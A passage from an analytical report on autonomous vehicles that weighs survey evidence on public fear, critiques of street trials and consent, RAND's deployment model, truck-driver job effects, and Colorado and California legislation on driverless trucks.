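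By January 2018 fear had dropped to 63%. *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reports AAA's estimate that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle than a year before. The beer run, 15 months earlier, is an unlikely cause. To link the drop to any demonstration, AAA would have needed to know which respondents had seen it and whether their views had changed more than other people's.

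The evidence that crashes affect public opinion is better. Two months after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, fear of driverless vehicles among American drivers was back up to 73%, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). It was still 71% the following year, which AAA attributed to recent high-profile accidents (*Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, Cars.com). The timing fits, and the ten-point rise since January is more than sampling error would normally produce. However, the January figure was unusually low compared with those before and after it. If it was partly a fluke, some of the rise would have happened without the crash.

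Later swings also make it harder to attribute changes in public fear to single events. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports that fear rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. AAA usually publishes its survey in early spring, so this rise came before the Cruise crash of October 2023. Fear was slightly lower in the next survey, after that crash.

Trust has since risen from 9% to 13%, but this small recovery is uncertain. Kelley Blue Book reports that AAA questioned 888 adults in 2025, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Chance alone might produce a rise of about four points between two surveys of that size.

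### A series with unchanged wording

*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, is a better guide to the trend. The foundation, a research charity that the motor club set up, defined the automation levels the same way every year. About 2,000 drivers took part each time, after watching a video that explained the levels. The researchers left out people who said they understood nothing about the subject.

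Trust in Level 2 systems rose between 2019 and 2025, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Drivers also became less comfortable with the idea of fully automated robotaxis, buses and private cars, but more comfortable with fully automated trains. So they were turning against vehicles that drive themselves in traffic rather than automation in general.

The foundation also tracked 316 drivers who answered in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. It asked which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. About 35% chose a lower level the second time and 23% a higher one. The share who preferred Level 4 or 5 fell from 34% to about 25%. Some of this change is random variation in people's answers, and someone who starts at Level 5 can only move down. But random variation would also move people up from the lower levels, and clearly more people moved down than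 up. The 316 are not a representative sample, so their answers support the main trend but could not establish it alone.

Trust fell during those years even though robotaxis went from small trials to tens of millions of driverless miles and the evidence for Waymo's safety became much stronger. The foundation suggests that news coverage may have contributed, such as reports of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through active police scenes. That is plausible, but the survey did not measure what people had read or watched.

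Public opinion of driverless cars may have started to improve since 2025. In an earlier survey also called *Driverless Cars*, YouGov found that 19% of Americans expected the cars to have a positive effect on road safety and 39% a negative one. By May 2026 the figures were 28% and 32%. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) also says Americans may be warming to the cars.

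### Do people change their minds after a ride?

People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more comfortable with them. In Pew's survey, 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, found a similar gap in a survey of 8,567 US adults in early 2026. Among past riders, 72% would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else.

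People choose whether to ride in a self-driving car, and those who are already comfortable with the idea are more likely to do so. This self-selection could explain the whole gap Pew found, even if riding changed no one's mind, so the gap doesn't show that a ride reduces fear.

The gap in comfort between riders and non-riders would appear without rides changing anyone's mind if people who were already very comfortable were about nine times as likely as others to take a ride. Among 1,000 adults who match Pew's results, about 50 have ridden, and 20 of those are very comfortable. Of the 950 who have not ridden, about 48 are very comfortable. If all 68 very comfortable people felt that way from the start, then 20 of the 68 (29%) went for a ride, compared with 30 of the other 932 (3%).

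Differences that large do occur. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. People with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden in one as those with some college education, and people in the richest households were nearly four times as likely as those in the poorest. Younger, richer and more educated people were also more comfortable with the cars. Researchers can adjust for age and income, but adjusting for a person's earlier enthusiasm is harder because nobody recorded it before the ride.

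Comparisons between owners and between cities have the same weakness. In 2016 AAA found that drivers whose cars had semi-autonomous features were 75% more likely to trust the technology, and suggested that gradual experience could ease fears. Many of those drivers had presumably bought the features because they already liked them. InsideEVs' *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports that acceptance is higher in cities where Waymo operates. In the Texas poll, too, Austin, where Waymo was already driving in 2024, had the most people who considered the vehicles safe. But Waymo may choose cities where people like new technology.

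People who live near robotaxis do not necessarily accept them either. In a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% had recently used a robotaxi service, and most remained sceptical about its safety (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026)).

Surveying the same people before and after a ride would solve part of the problem, because it would record each person's earlier view. Volunteers would still be more curious than average, and some might answer more favorably out of politeness to their hosts. The most convincing design would offer rides to a random half of the volunteers and survey both halves a few months later, because any lasting difference between them would then come from the offer.

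Even if that study found a large effect, it would show only that people felt safer. It would not show that they had learned how safe the car was, because one smooth ride, like the beer run, is very weak evidence of safety.

Experience also seems to have little effect on what people want from government. Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and the same share wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. Riders were as likely as non-riders to hold these views, although they were about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. These figures don't support the hope some companies may have that demonstrations will win people over to looser rules.

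### What news and information can do

AAA has argued that hands-on exposure and "stronger education" would ease people's fears, Insurance Journal reported in 2019. A later survey by the market-research firm J.D. Power and an MIT research group does not support the claim about education. In 2026, 58% of Americans could correctly define full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, but their confidence in the technology had not changed, Pavlov reports in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*.

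Bad news can have a faster effect, at least on people who are already opposed. In January 2026 ABATE of Illinois, a motorcyclists' group, commissioned a survey of 503 likely voters in Chicago, its suburbs and two counties near St Louis. At first, 38% had a favourable view of driverless taxis and 50% an unfavourable one. The respondents then heard about four proposed safety rules and about problems with Waymo's cars, such as driving past stopped school buses. Afterwards, 36% had a favourable view and 54% an unfavourable one.

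Miller reports, though, that over the same questions the share with a "very unfavourable" view rose 13 points, from 22% to 35%, while the total unfavourable share rose only four. Most of the 13-point rise must therefore have come from people who already disliked the taxis and came to dislike them more.

Everyone in ABATE's survey heard the same one-sided information, so it was not a proper experiment. Some people might have given a stronger answer only because the interviewer had raised the subject again. An experiment would randomly assign people to read about a crash, a successful trip or neither. If the stories were about self-driving trucks, it could also measure how safe people would feel sharing a highway with one and what rules they wanted, which are the attitudes a run like Otto's might affect.

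In a survey by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 61% of respondents thought that minimum safety requirements set by the government would deal with their worries. The group campaigns for such requirements, so it had a reason to ask, and people are not always good at predicting what will reassure them. Still, even a flawless demonstration would not itself put those requirements in place.

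## What have researchers and truck drivers objected to?

Polls show roughly how many people distrust self-driving vehicles but give few of their reasons. Researchers who study the trials, and truck drivers who expect to lose work, have made more specific complaints. They argue that people learn less from the trials than the organisers claim, that other road users never agreed to take part, that public engagement is mostly persuasion, and that driverless trucks threaten jobs and safety.

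### Do street trials test what they claim to test?

Between February 2016 and November 2018, the sociologist Noortje Marres attended government-funded trials of self-driving vehicles in London, Milton Keynes and Coventry. The organisers said they wanted to see how the vehicles would cope with real streets and the people on them. The lead engineer of GATEway, a trial of driverless shuttles in Greenwich, London, said the vehicles would "learn how to get along with city transport". In *Co-existence or displacement*, Marres (2020) describes streets where the vehicles had little chance to learn this.

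In Coventry the test cars drove along a fenced-off stretch of road. In Milton Keynes driverless pods ran on pedestrian paths where cyclists were not welcome, and a marshal asked Marres to get out of a pod's way. When Marres asked whether the pod could detect pedestrians, the marshal replied that this was a public demonstration with notable guests inside. In Greenwich the organisers marked out a special route for the shuttle, resurfaced it and monitored it by camera. Apparently, the shuttle did not run when too many people were about.

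Marres accepts that such precautions make sense for an unfinished machine. But a vehicle that can operate around people only after marshals have moved them aside has not passed the test the organisers announced. The results apply to the vehicle, the fence and the marshals together, just as the beer run's result applied to the whole convoy.

The trials also affected people in ways the organisers had not set out to study. Cyclists in Greenwich lost a riverside bike lane to the shuttle. A group called the Pedestrian Liberation Front considered a formal complaint about a trial of driverless delivery vans in nearby Woolwich. Marres argues that a real test of "co-existence" would examine who has to give way to whom, and whether they can work it out between them.

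A system demonstrated at a test site near Nuneaton warned drivers that a fire engine was approaching. Marres asked how drivers would make room for it together if only some of their cars had received the warning, a question engineers can easily miss. After a few seconds, the demonstrator replied that they assumed the equipment would be mandatory for all cars.

As an alternative, Marres and colleagues collected local tweets about driverless cars, then invited engineers, designers and policymakers to a driving simulator to discuss the concerns raised in them. Participants stuck notes on the car and placed cardboard figures around it. One participant worried that a car announcing an "old lady on board" would stigmatise its passenger. Researchers can use this kind of exercise to find problems that nobody had put on a list of technical tests, but not to measure how common or serious those problems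 are, particularly when starting from only 662 tweets.

Stilgoe makes the related argument that society, as well as the machine, has to learn after a test or a crash. He calls this "social learning". His main example is the death of Joshua Brown in Florida in May 2016. Brown's Tesla was on Autopilot, a system he was required to supervise, when it failed to detect a white truck crossing the road and hit the trailer at 74 mph. The crash became public only in late June, when Tesla published a blog post describing Autopilot as in a "public beta phase".

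Stilgoe objects that companies respond to such failures by improving their own software, which he calls a "privatization of learning". The next version may be better, but regulators, competitors and other drivers learn little about what went wrong. Aviation is much better at sharing these lessons, and Stilgoe recommends that self-driving companies share their data.

Developers can fairly reply that real roads reveal faults they would miss elsewhere. In *Mutual Benefit*, Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) give the example of a Google car that met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, which no plausible simulation would have included. Otto's trouble near Mile High Stadium was more useful, because it led to a repair before anyone left the driver's seat.

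This is a good defence of testing on open roads, but it applies poorly to the trials that Marres watched, because fences and marshals remove the surprises that make testing on a real street worth the risk. It also leaves Stilgoe's objection unanswered, since another company's truck could have failed on the same curve a month later. Goedicke and colleagues want regulators to make companies share detailed records of disengagements, near misses and crashes during tests. Companies treat this information as a competitive asset, so few are likely to share it voluntarily.

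### Two ideas of proof

The disagreement is partly about what would count as proof of safety. Between 2019 and 2021, Stilgoe's team interviewed 50 people who developed, studied or made policy on self-driving cars in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. He found two ideas of proof among them, which he calls "safety in numbers" and "safety by design".

Under the "safety in numbers" approach, a company drives a large number of miles, counts the crashes and compares the rate with the known rate for human drivers. It doesn't have to explain why the software behaves as it does. Google worked this way from the start, offering its engineers large bonuses if their cars covered about 100,000 miles. Under "safety by design", engineers identify the ways a vehicle could kill someone, then show what prevents each of them and what happens if a sensor or computer fails. The interviewees who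 favoured this second approach were more likely to have worked on other systems where failures can be fatal.

Each group reasonably criticized the other. One researcher said that 100 million miles in the Nevada desert would not help someone who wanted to use the car in London. A machine learning specialist replied to demands for explainable software by pointing to vaccines, which people accept because of statistical evidence that they do more good than harm.

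The Tempe crash supports the designers. Despite Uber's many test miles there, its software made no allowance for jaywalking. A reviewer could have found this flaw by asking how the software predicted a pedestrian's path. But reviewers can only ask about dangers they have thought of, and a crash record as large as Waymo's includes the effects of dangers nobody anticipated.

The beer run was weak evidence on either view. It was far too short to establish a crash rate, and a film of an empty seat could not show what the truck would have done if its steering or main computer had failed.

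### Did other road users agree to take part?

When robotaxi companies tried to expand in San Francisco, some residents objected that they had become experimental subjects. "We did not consent to this", one told the state regulator, in a comment quoted in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023). Others compared themselves to guinea pigs and lab rats. People who write to a regulator are rarely typical, but their objection about consent doesn't depend on how many others share it.

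Goedicke and colleagues base their objection to road tests on US rules for medical and social research, which normally require informed consent from anyone a study puts at risk. A passenger can consent before getting into a test car, but pedestrians can't because no company could ask everyone its cars might pass. The rules mainly cover federally funded research, so they don't legally bind most developers, but the ethical problem is the same.

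Emergency medicine offers a possible solution. Researchers testing a new treatment on unconscious patients cannot ask for their consent, but a review board may approve the study, case by case, if the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish their findings. Goedicke and colleagues think approval by a public authority can serve much the same purpose for road tests, as long as the authority has enough information to decide properly.

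Otto's Nevada drive and Uber's tests in Arizona fell well short of this standard. Colorado came closer by vetting the beer run, but the public learned of it only afterwards, so drivers on Interstate 25 that night had no chance to object or stay away. Marres says organisers in Coventry and Milton Keynes used media embargoes to keep tests from the public until they were over. *Reciprocity Deficits* (Taylor, Marres and colleagues, 2025) also criticises the lack of public consent for British street trials between 2016 and 2020.

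Ordinary driving also imposes risks without consent, as when a learner driver passes a pedestrian, so the lack of individual consent is not enough to make a road test wrong. But most adults who face the risk from other drivers also drive, or depend on people who do. In a road test, the public bears the risk while the company keeps most of the knowledge. Goedicke and colleagues regard shared data as partial compensation.

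### How many lives might delay cost?

A more ambitious reply is that caution can also lead to deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared two policies for self-driving cars. One would allow sales once the cars are slightly safer than the average human driver, and the other only once they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives a US example of each.

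| Assumption or result | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | nearly perfect |
| Cars reach 80% of all miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference between the early and late scenarios is more than half a million lives. Little of it can come from the barely better cars of the early 2020s, because few people would own one. The early scenario assumes that the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before cars go on sale in the late scenario. Most of the benefit therefore comes from very safe cars becoming common sooner. This assumes that cars improve faster when more people use them.

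In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined, introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long term. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because every scenario used the same model. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in the model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, that the user has to supply the cars' initial safety, their rate of improvement and how quickly people adopt them. The model calculates what follows from these guesses and does not predict any of them.

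It would also be very hard to know when a car was 10% safer. Proving a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula in Kalra's earlier work with Paddock. A regulator who tried to follow the early policy might approve a car that was worse than human drivers. Kalra also acknowledged that a backlash after a crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the best policy probably lay somewhere between the two. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said this had not influenced the work.

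The argument is a good reason not to demand perfection, but a much weaker answer to people who object to road tests, because it concerns cars that are already safer than human drivers. Uber's prototype in Tempe was not. The total number of lives saved also does not determine who should bear the risk in the meantime. At workshops that Stilgoe helped to run for the British government, one participant accepted that engineers would learn from accidents but did not want their own family to be in them.

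### Is public engagement a way of winning acceptance?

Those workshops were part of a public dialogue with 150 people in five places in 2018 and 2019. The UK's Department for Transport presented the dialogue as a way of putting people at the heart of policy, but also wrote that the technology's full benefits depended on building public trust. Critics see a conflict between these aims, because an organiser who needs the public's approval has less reason to ask open questions.

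In *Rejecting acceptance*, Stilgoe and Cohen (2021) describe the usual model of engagement, in which people become aware of the technology, then accept it and finally adopt it. On this view, opposition is a sign that someone has not yet heard enough. *Rejecting acceptance* criticizes the model for treating people as future users, when they are also citizens with a say in how their streets are used. It also criticizes the model for assuming that the technology is already settled, so the public can only accept or reject it.

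The GATEway project in Greenwich seems to have followed this model. For the thesis *The Participatory, Communicative, and Organisational Dimensions of Public-Making* (2018), McDowell-Naylor spent more than two years observing the project and interviewing people involved in it. The organisers held workshops, offered shuttle rides and invited people to rate their journeys online. McDowell-Naylor concludes that all this was "highly managed and instrumental" and produced knowledge about the public that helped the government carry out a strategy it had already chosen. Marres quotes one organiser from the thesis who said "we don't want any dramas", since a drama would probably mean that something had gone wrong.

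Waymo's 2017 campaign in Phoenix was more openly promotional. The company called it a public education campaign and talked of a "national dialogue", but according to McDowell-Naylor, its billboards, radio advertisements and website gave people almost no way to respond. Some developers sincerely believe that the public needs to be taught about self-driving cars. In interviews reported in *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*, engineers spoke of "educating the public", and one wondered whether they would have to tell people not to walk out in front of cars.

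Participants in the British dialogue generally supported self-driving vehicles, provided there was proof of safety, widely shared benefits, good effects on jobs, clear accountability and new regulatory bodies. Their answers suggest that a more open question can bring out conditions like these, which a survey asking how comfortable people would feel in a driverless car can't. But Stilgoe and Cohen point out that a dialogue matters only if officials are willing to change their plans because of it.

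Developers can fairly reply that some fears are mistaken and that familiarity can correct them. Many Americans' low opinion of driverless cars, for example, does not match Waymo's crash record. Field studies cited in *An acceptance divergence?* found that people were more willing to use automated vehicles after riding in a shuttle. Giving people accurate information or letting them try something for themselves is not manipulative.

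A pleasant ride would reduce justified fears just as well as mistaken ones. Passengers who took Uber's free rides before the Tempe crash may well have come away reassured. Familiarity corrects a mistake only when other evidence has already shown that the fear is mistaken, so companies that want to educate the public need to publish that evidence when they offer rides.

### What would happen to truck drivers?

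In 2016 Otto answered worries about jobs by saying that the driver would become a copilot. The company promised that drivers could rest on long stretches of highway while the truck continued to "make money for them", according to Robotics 24/7's *Uber’s Otto Self-Driving Autonomous Truck Makes It’s First (Budweiser Beer) Run*. By March 2017 Lior Ron was describing a different job, in which drivers would spend less time on highways and more time taking trucks through cities, Fortune (2017) reported. The magazine objected that Ron had not mentioned Uber's work on cars that could drive in cities without people.

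These are two different futures for the driver. If drivers work only in cities, nobody needs to be in the cab on the highway, so trucking companies have a strong reason to remove the copilot as soon as the technology allows.

The copilot idea suited owner-operators, who own their trucks and would keep the extra income, but that advantage might not last. If most trucks could run day and night, competition would probably lower the price per mile, and owner-operators would be bidding against fleets with no drivers to pay.

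The Teamsters union opposes driverless trucks over both jobs and safety. Teamsters California (2026) presented its lawsuit against the state's new truck rules as a way to protect the public. The union also says the rules could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*).

*DOT study predicts no mass layoffs from driverless trucks* reports a far smaller federal estimate, that even rapid adoption would lead to at most 11,000 layoffs of long-haul drivers over five years, or 1.7% of them. That implies a national long-haul workforce of about 650,000, so the Teamsters' 400,000 presumably includes other kinds of drivers or workers. The two figures also measure different things, since the union's has no five-year limit and a count of layoffs leaves out jobs that disappear when a company doesn't replace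 a retiring driver. Few layoffs would be good for today's drivers, but the occupation could still disappear over time.

Torc, a developer of automated trucks, goes further and says that automation will "augment and improve, not replace" the workforce. Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025) cites forecasts that freight will grow by about 24% between 2024 and 2035 and that more than 240,000 driving jobs will become available each year. Neither figure proves the claim, because more freight does not require more drivers if the additional trucks drive themselves, and a job also becomes available whenever somebody quits, which happens often in an industry whose annual turnover Torc puts above 70%.

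Job quality may matter as much as the number of jobs. *Will advances in autonomous technology degrade job quality in the trucking industry?* (Brenneis, 2018) summarises a study by Steve Viscelli of the University of Pennsylvania. Viscelli thought it most likely that within 25 years, trucks would drive themselves on the highway part of trips over 150 miles, with or without a person on board. Trucking might gain jobs overall, but many could be among the worst in the industry, while some of the better-paid ones disappeared. The Teamsters cite this research. Viscelli was warning about what would happen without changes in policy, so his warning supports rules on pay and conditions at least as well as it supports a ban.

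The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) that the Teamsters have always adapted to new technology and are now obstructing it. The comparison with earlier technology is weak, because the trucks that replaced horses still needed drivers.

Supporters of driverless trucks also say that the trucks would save lives (Black, 2026, *Driverless trucks can save lives on America's roads*). They may be right, but trucks have not yet driven enough miles without a person on board to show it. For the same reason, the Teamsters cannot show that the trucks are more dangerous than human drivers.

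*Autonomous Trucking* (D'Agostino and Fuller, 2026), a review from the University of California, Davis, treats work and safety as a single problem. It draws on existing research and expert interviews about driverless trucks, driver-assistance systems and platooning, in which trucks follow one another closely under electronic control. The review found that all three would still need people to test, supervise and maintain the vehicles, some in the cab and others remotely. A companion brief, UC ITS's *Autonomous Trucks at a Crossroads*, reports that the researchers spoke to 18 experts from industry, labour and government.

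This finding is only partly reassuring, because a role can survive while most of the people in it lose their jobs. For example, one remote worker might supervise ten trucks that used to have ten drivers. The review recommends retraining and says that job quality will depend on regulation, but it does not claim that the new work will be as plentiful or well paid as the old.

D'Agostino and Fuller also expect partial automation to spread faster than driverless trucks, and see it as a chance to improve safety and keep drivers in the industry. Many truckers may therefore keep their jobs for the next few years but spend more time supervising a machine. The Tempe investigation found that people are very poor at this, so rules on working hours, breaks and monitoring in the cab would affect crash risk as well as the quality of the job.

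## How have these responses shaped the law?

Since the beer run, unions and technology companies have had the most visible influence on American law about self-driving trucks. Crashes have mostly led regulators to suspend companies, as happened after those in Tempe and San Francisco. The beer run itself had less influence. It probably affected how Colorado officials vet self-driving vehicles, but nothing in the legislative record shows that it caused the law Colorado passed seven months later. Otto's unlicensed drive in Nevada may have had a clearer effect, because officials there soon asked for the power to fine companies that test without approval.

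### Colorado's 2017 law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 17-213*, approved by the governor on 1 June 2017, allows anyone to use a Level 4 or 5 system that can obey every state and federal law that applies to what it does. The system must follow rules about the physical act of driving but is exempt from those meant for a human driver, such as the need for a licence. Cities and state agencies may not set standards for automated driving that differ from those for human drivers.

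In Colorado, a company whose system cannot obey every law needs approval from the State Patrol and the state transportation department before testing it. Testing without approval is a traffic infraction, and police can impound the vehicle until the company gets approval or swears not to use the system in the state without it. Losing the truck would have been a much bigger problem for Otto than a small fine.

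The law also clears up part of the uncertainty about the beer run, which Shailen Bhatt could only call "not illegal". It defines a human operator as a person in the vehicle with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Walter Martin, in the sleeper berth, would not have met that definition, so the software would legally have been driving. Under this law, Otto could have made the same trip without asking the state if the truck could obey all the relevant traffic laws. Otto's tests and inspections in 2016 were therefore stricter than anything Colorado now requires in advance for such a truck.

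In its stated reasons, the legislature cited more than 600 road deaths in Colorado in 2016 and suggested that automated driving could cut deaths by up to 90%, because human error contributes to most crashes. That figure is very optimistic, since it makes no allowance for new errors by the software. The legislature also cited mobility for elderly and disabled people and Colorado's reputation as a centre of advanced technology, but it did not mention Otto or beer.

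The committee records do not mention the run either. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB17-213* (2017) lists the witnesses at the Senate hearing on 16 March. General Motors, Lockheed Martin and a representative of Panasonic and the shuttle maker EasyMile supported the bill. Uber, which owned Otto, was neutral, and the Colorado Motor Carriers Association opposed the bill as written. The second *Bill Summary for SB17-213* (2017) shows that by the House hearing, the truckers' association had become neutral and the state transportation department had moved from neutral to supportive. The Service Employees International Union testified against the bill. Both summaries are short, so a witness could have talked about the beer run without the summaries mentioning it.

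Legislators had certainly been reminded of the run. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), a briefing by the legislature's own researchers, opens with the 51,744 cans of Budweiser that travelled down Interstate 25 "while Coloradans were sleeping". A library record for the briefing (Ruedebusch, 2017, *Autonomous vehicles*) dates it to March 2017, the month of the Senate hearing, and the library had catalogued it by early April, although the legislature's website gives the later date of November 2018. Katie Ruedebusch, who wrote it, also answered a question at the House hearing. This shows that the run was a familiar example when the legislature took up the bill, but not that it changed anyone's vote.

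Owen Hill, a Republican senator who sponsored the bill, gave other reasons. He said the sponsors soon realised that they could not answer basic questions about insurance or driving in snow, so they chose "a very light touch", according to Colorado Public Radio's *Lawmakers Put ‘Light Touch’ On Regulations* (2017). He did not want to regulate the vehicles "out of existence" before anyone had answers. He also wanted to stop a single town from blocking the drive between Colorado Springs and Denver, which was part of the beer truck's route.

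Governor John Hickenlooper signed the bill in front of a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt. Governing's *Driverless Car Testing Gets the Right of Way in Colorado* reports that the car was being trucked from Michigan to Arizona for tests. General Motors had testified for the bill twice, so its support is much better documented than any effect Otto's demonstration had on the bill.

### The beer run and Colorado's approval process

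The run's effect on the officials who had to apply the law is easier to trace. Hernandez, the State Patrol's chief, told the US Senate in September 2017 that the demonstration had given important experience to the agencies responsible for the legal framework. That month, a task force from the patrol, the transportation department and the revenue department began meeting monthly to work out the approval process.

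According to slides by the Colorado Department of Transportation (2018), an applicant had to certify its safety assessment, drivers, vehicles and insurance, and describe the system's operating conditions. Hernandez lists the same four certifications for Otto in 2016. The three agencies had been working together on self-driving vehicles since 2016, according to the slides.

The match is good evidence that officials reused what they had learned from Otto, but they might have arrived at much the same list without the beer run, because the task force based its checklist on federal guidance that officials had already used in 2016. The run at least gave them practice in applying the guidance to a real truck.

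EasyMile, an early applicant, asked on 2 November 2017 to test a shuttle for two hours on the afternoon of 4 December. At that time, the process included a chance for officials to observe the vehicle operating safely. In a later application packet, the Colorado Department of Transportation (2021) described the requirements as basic information about safety, insurance and data sharing, and the company's own certification of its drivers and vehicles. One stated aim was to avoid "unnecessarily" prohibiting vehicles that cannot follow all the rules of the road.

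Colorado's 2017 law requires approval only for self-driving systems that cannot obey every applicable law, and the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles* describes the policy the same way. TSS Colorado's *As autonomous vehicles proliferate, Colorado officials debate the need for more regulation* (2025) overstates the task force's power by stating that it must approve any self-driving vehicle a company wants to test. The law creates no procedure for checking a company's belief that its system needs no approval.

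### Two vetoes in Colorado

In 2025, Colorado's House Bill 1122 would have banned automated commercial vehicles unless someone with a commercial driver's licence was on board, watching the driving and ready to intervene. The fine would have been $1,000 for a first offence and $2,000 for a second, doubling with each further offence, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Motor Vehicle* (2025).

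The bill would have required the person to sit in the driver's seat only if the truck carried hazardous materials. Beer is not hazardous, so the bill might have allowed Martin to watch from the sleeper berth. It would not have allowed him to read a catalogue, as he does in Otto's film.

A union campaign contributed to this bill. Larry Liston, a Republican who sponsored it in the Senate, told TSS Colorado that the Teamsters had approached him and his Democratic co-sponsor, Tom Sullivan. A railway union also supported it. Its representative, Carl Smith, told senators that driverless trucks would have an unfair advantage over railways, a motive separate from road safety. Sheila Lieder, the bill's author, gave safety and jobs as reasons, and pointed to Paccar's decision to put observers back in its automated trucks.

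The Consumer Technology Association (2025), an industry group, wrote to Governor Jared Polis on 9 May asking him to veto the bill, arguing that it would hinder innovation and limit the safety benefits of automation. The State Patrol, which had escorted Otto's truck in 2016, also opposed the bill (Colorado General Assembly, *Bill Summary for HB25-1122*, 2025).

The bill passed the House 55 to 9 and the Senate 27 to 8, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks* (2025). Polis vetoed it on 29 May (CDLLife, *Colorado Governor vetoes bill to require a CDL holder*, 2025). He argued that it would undermine "a process that is currently working" and be the first ban of its kind in the country.

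Polis was right that the bill would have stopped driverless trucks, since it required a licensed driver on board. His praise for the existing process is less convincing. That process had approved shuttles and the slow trucks that shield road crews from traffic, which is little evidence that it could assess an 80,000-pound truck at highway speed. A company could also skip the process if it believed its truck could obey every law. The industry had asked for a veto in its letter, but Polis had often resisted regulating technology companies and might have vetoed the bill without it.

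Lieder tried again in 2026 with a more cautious bill. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026), the requirement for a licensed person would have expired in September 2031. The State Patrol's chief would have had to report on its safety effects by November 2030 and recommend whether to keep it. These provisions would have limited the harm if the requirement proved unnecessary. But the bill might not have produced much evidence about driverless trucks, because none could have operated in Colorado in the meantime.

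The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) told legislators the bill would signal that Colorado was "closed to innovation". The House passed it by a larger margin, 59 to 4, and the Senate again passed it by 27 to 8. Governor Polis vetoed it on 28 May 2026. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that he thought it would make roads less safe by keeping out technology that could prevent crashes. Kiowa County Press' *Governor Polis vetoes 4 bills passed by Colorado Legislature* (2026) gives the bill's weight threshold as 26,001 pounds, so the bill would not have affected robotaxis.

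In both years, more than two-thirds of each chamber voted for the bill, enough to override a veto, but the legislature had finished its annual session before Polis acted. The 2017 law therefore still applies, and Colorado does not require a licensed driver in an automated truck. Polis leaves office in January 2027, so a third bill would go to a different governor.

### California's long bar on heavy trucks

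Unlike Colorado, California did not let companies test self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds until 2026. The Teamsters wanted a law that would still apply if the DMV lifted this ban, so they backed Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a trained person in every heavy automated vehicle. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2023, writing that the DMV already had the power it needed. Ten days later, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits, but Newsom still vetoed a similar bill, Assembly Bill 2286, in September 2024.

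The DMV lifted the weight restriction on 28 April 2026. A developer of heavy trucks must now complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before applying to deploy them commercially. The application must include a safety case.

Five trucks each averaging 4,000 miles a week would take 25 weeks to drive 500,000 miles, though a company with experience in other states can finish the first stage sooner. Even a million miles without a crash over both stages would rule out only crash rates above about 3 per million miles, which is almost twice the rate for trucks with human drivers. The DMV therefore still has to rely heavily on the safety case.

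The rules also changed how police and firefighters deal with driverless vehicles of every size. According to Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* (2026), police can cite a company when its vehicle commits a moving violation. Companies must respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can electronically close an area during an emergency, and any automated vehicle inside must leave. A company that ignores such an order can have its permit restricted or suspended.

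These provisions partly carry out a 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777. They address problems that robotaxis caused in everyday service, such as stopping in traffic or driving into emergency scenes. A demonstration would rarely reveal such problems, because its organisers choose the route and often arrange for police to be there. The robotaxi service in San Francisco therefore probably influenced California's rules for emergencies more than any demonstration did.

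### The Teamsters' lawsuit and the first truck permits

The Teamsters objected to California's rules and to how the state had made them. In a statement that Overdrive quoted, two union leaders said such a large change belonged in the legislature, where the debate would be public. The union had reason to prefer the legislature, which had twice passed bills it supported, although Newsom had vetoed both.

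Teamsters California sued in Alameda County Superior Court on 5 August 2026. According to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, the union argues that the DMV avoided a duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks and did not properly consider the risk to other road users. It wants the court to repeal the rules. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, reports that the union sued several state agencies and that the dispute could fall to California's next governor, who takes office in January 2027.

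The case is mainly about procedure, so the judge can decide it without ruling on whether the trucks are safe. If the union wins, the weight limit will probably return, but the DMV could adopt the same rules again after doing the missing economic analysis. No ruling had been reported by early December.

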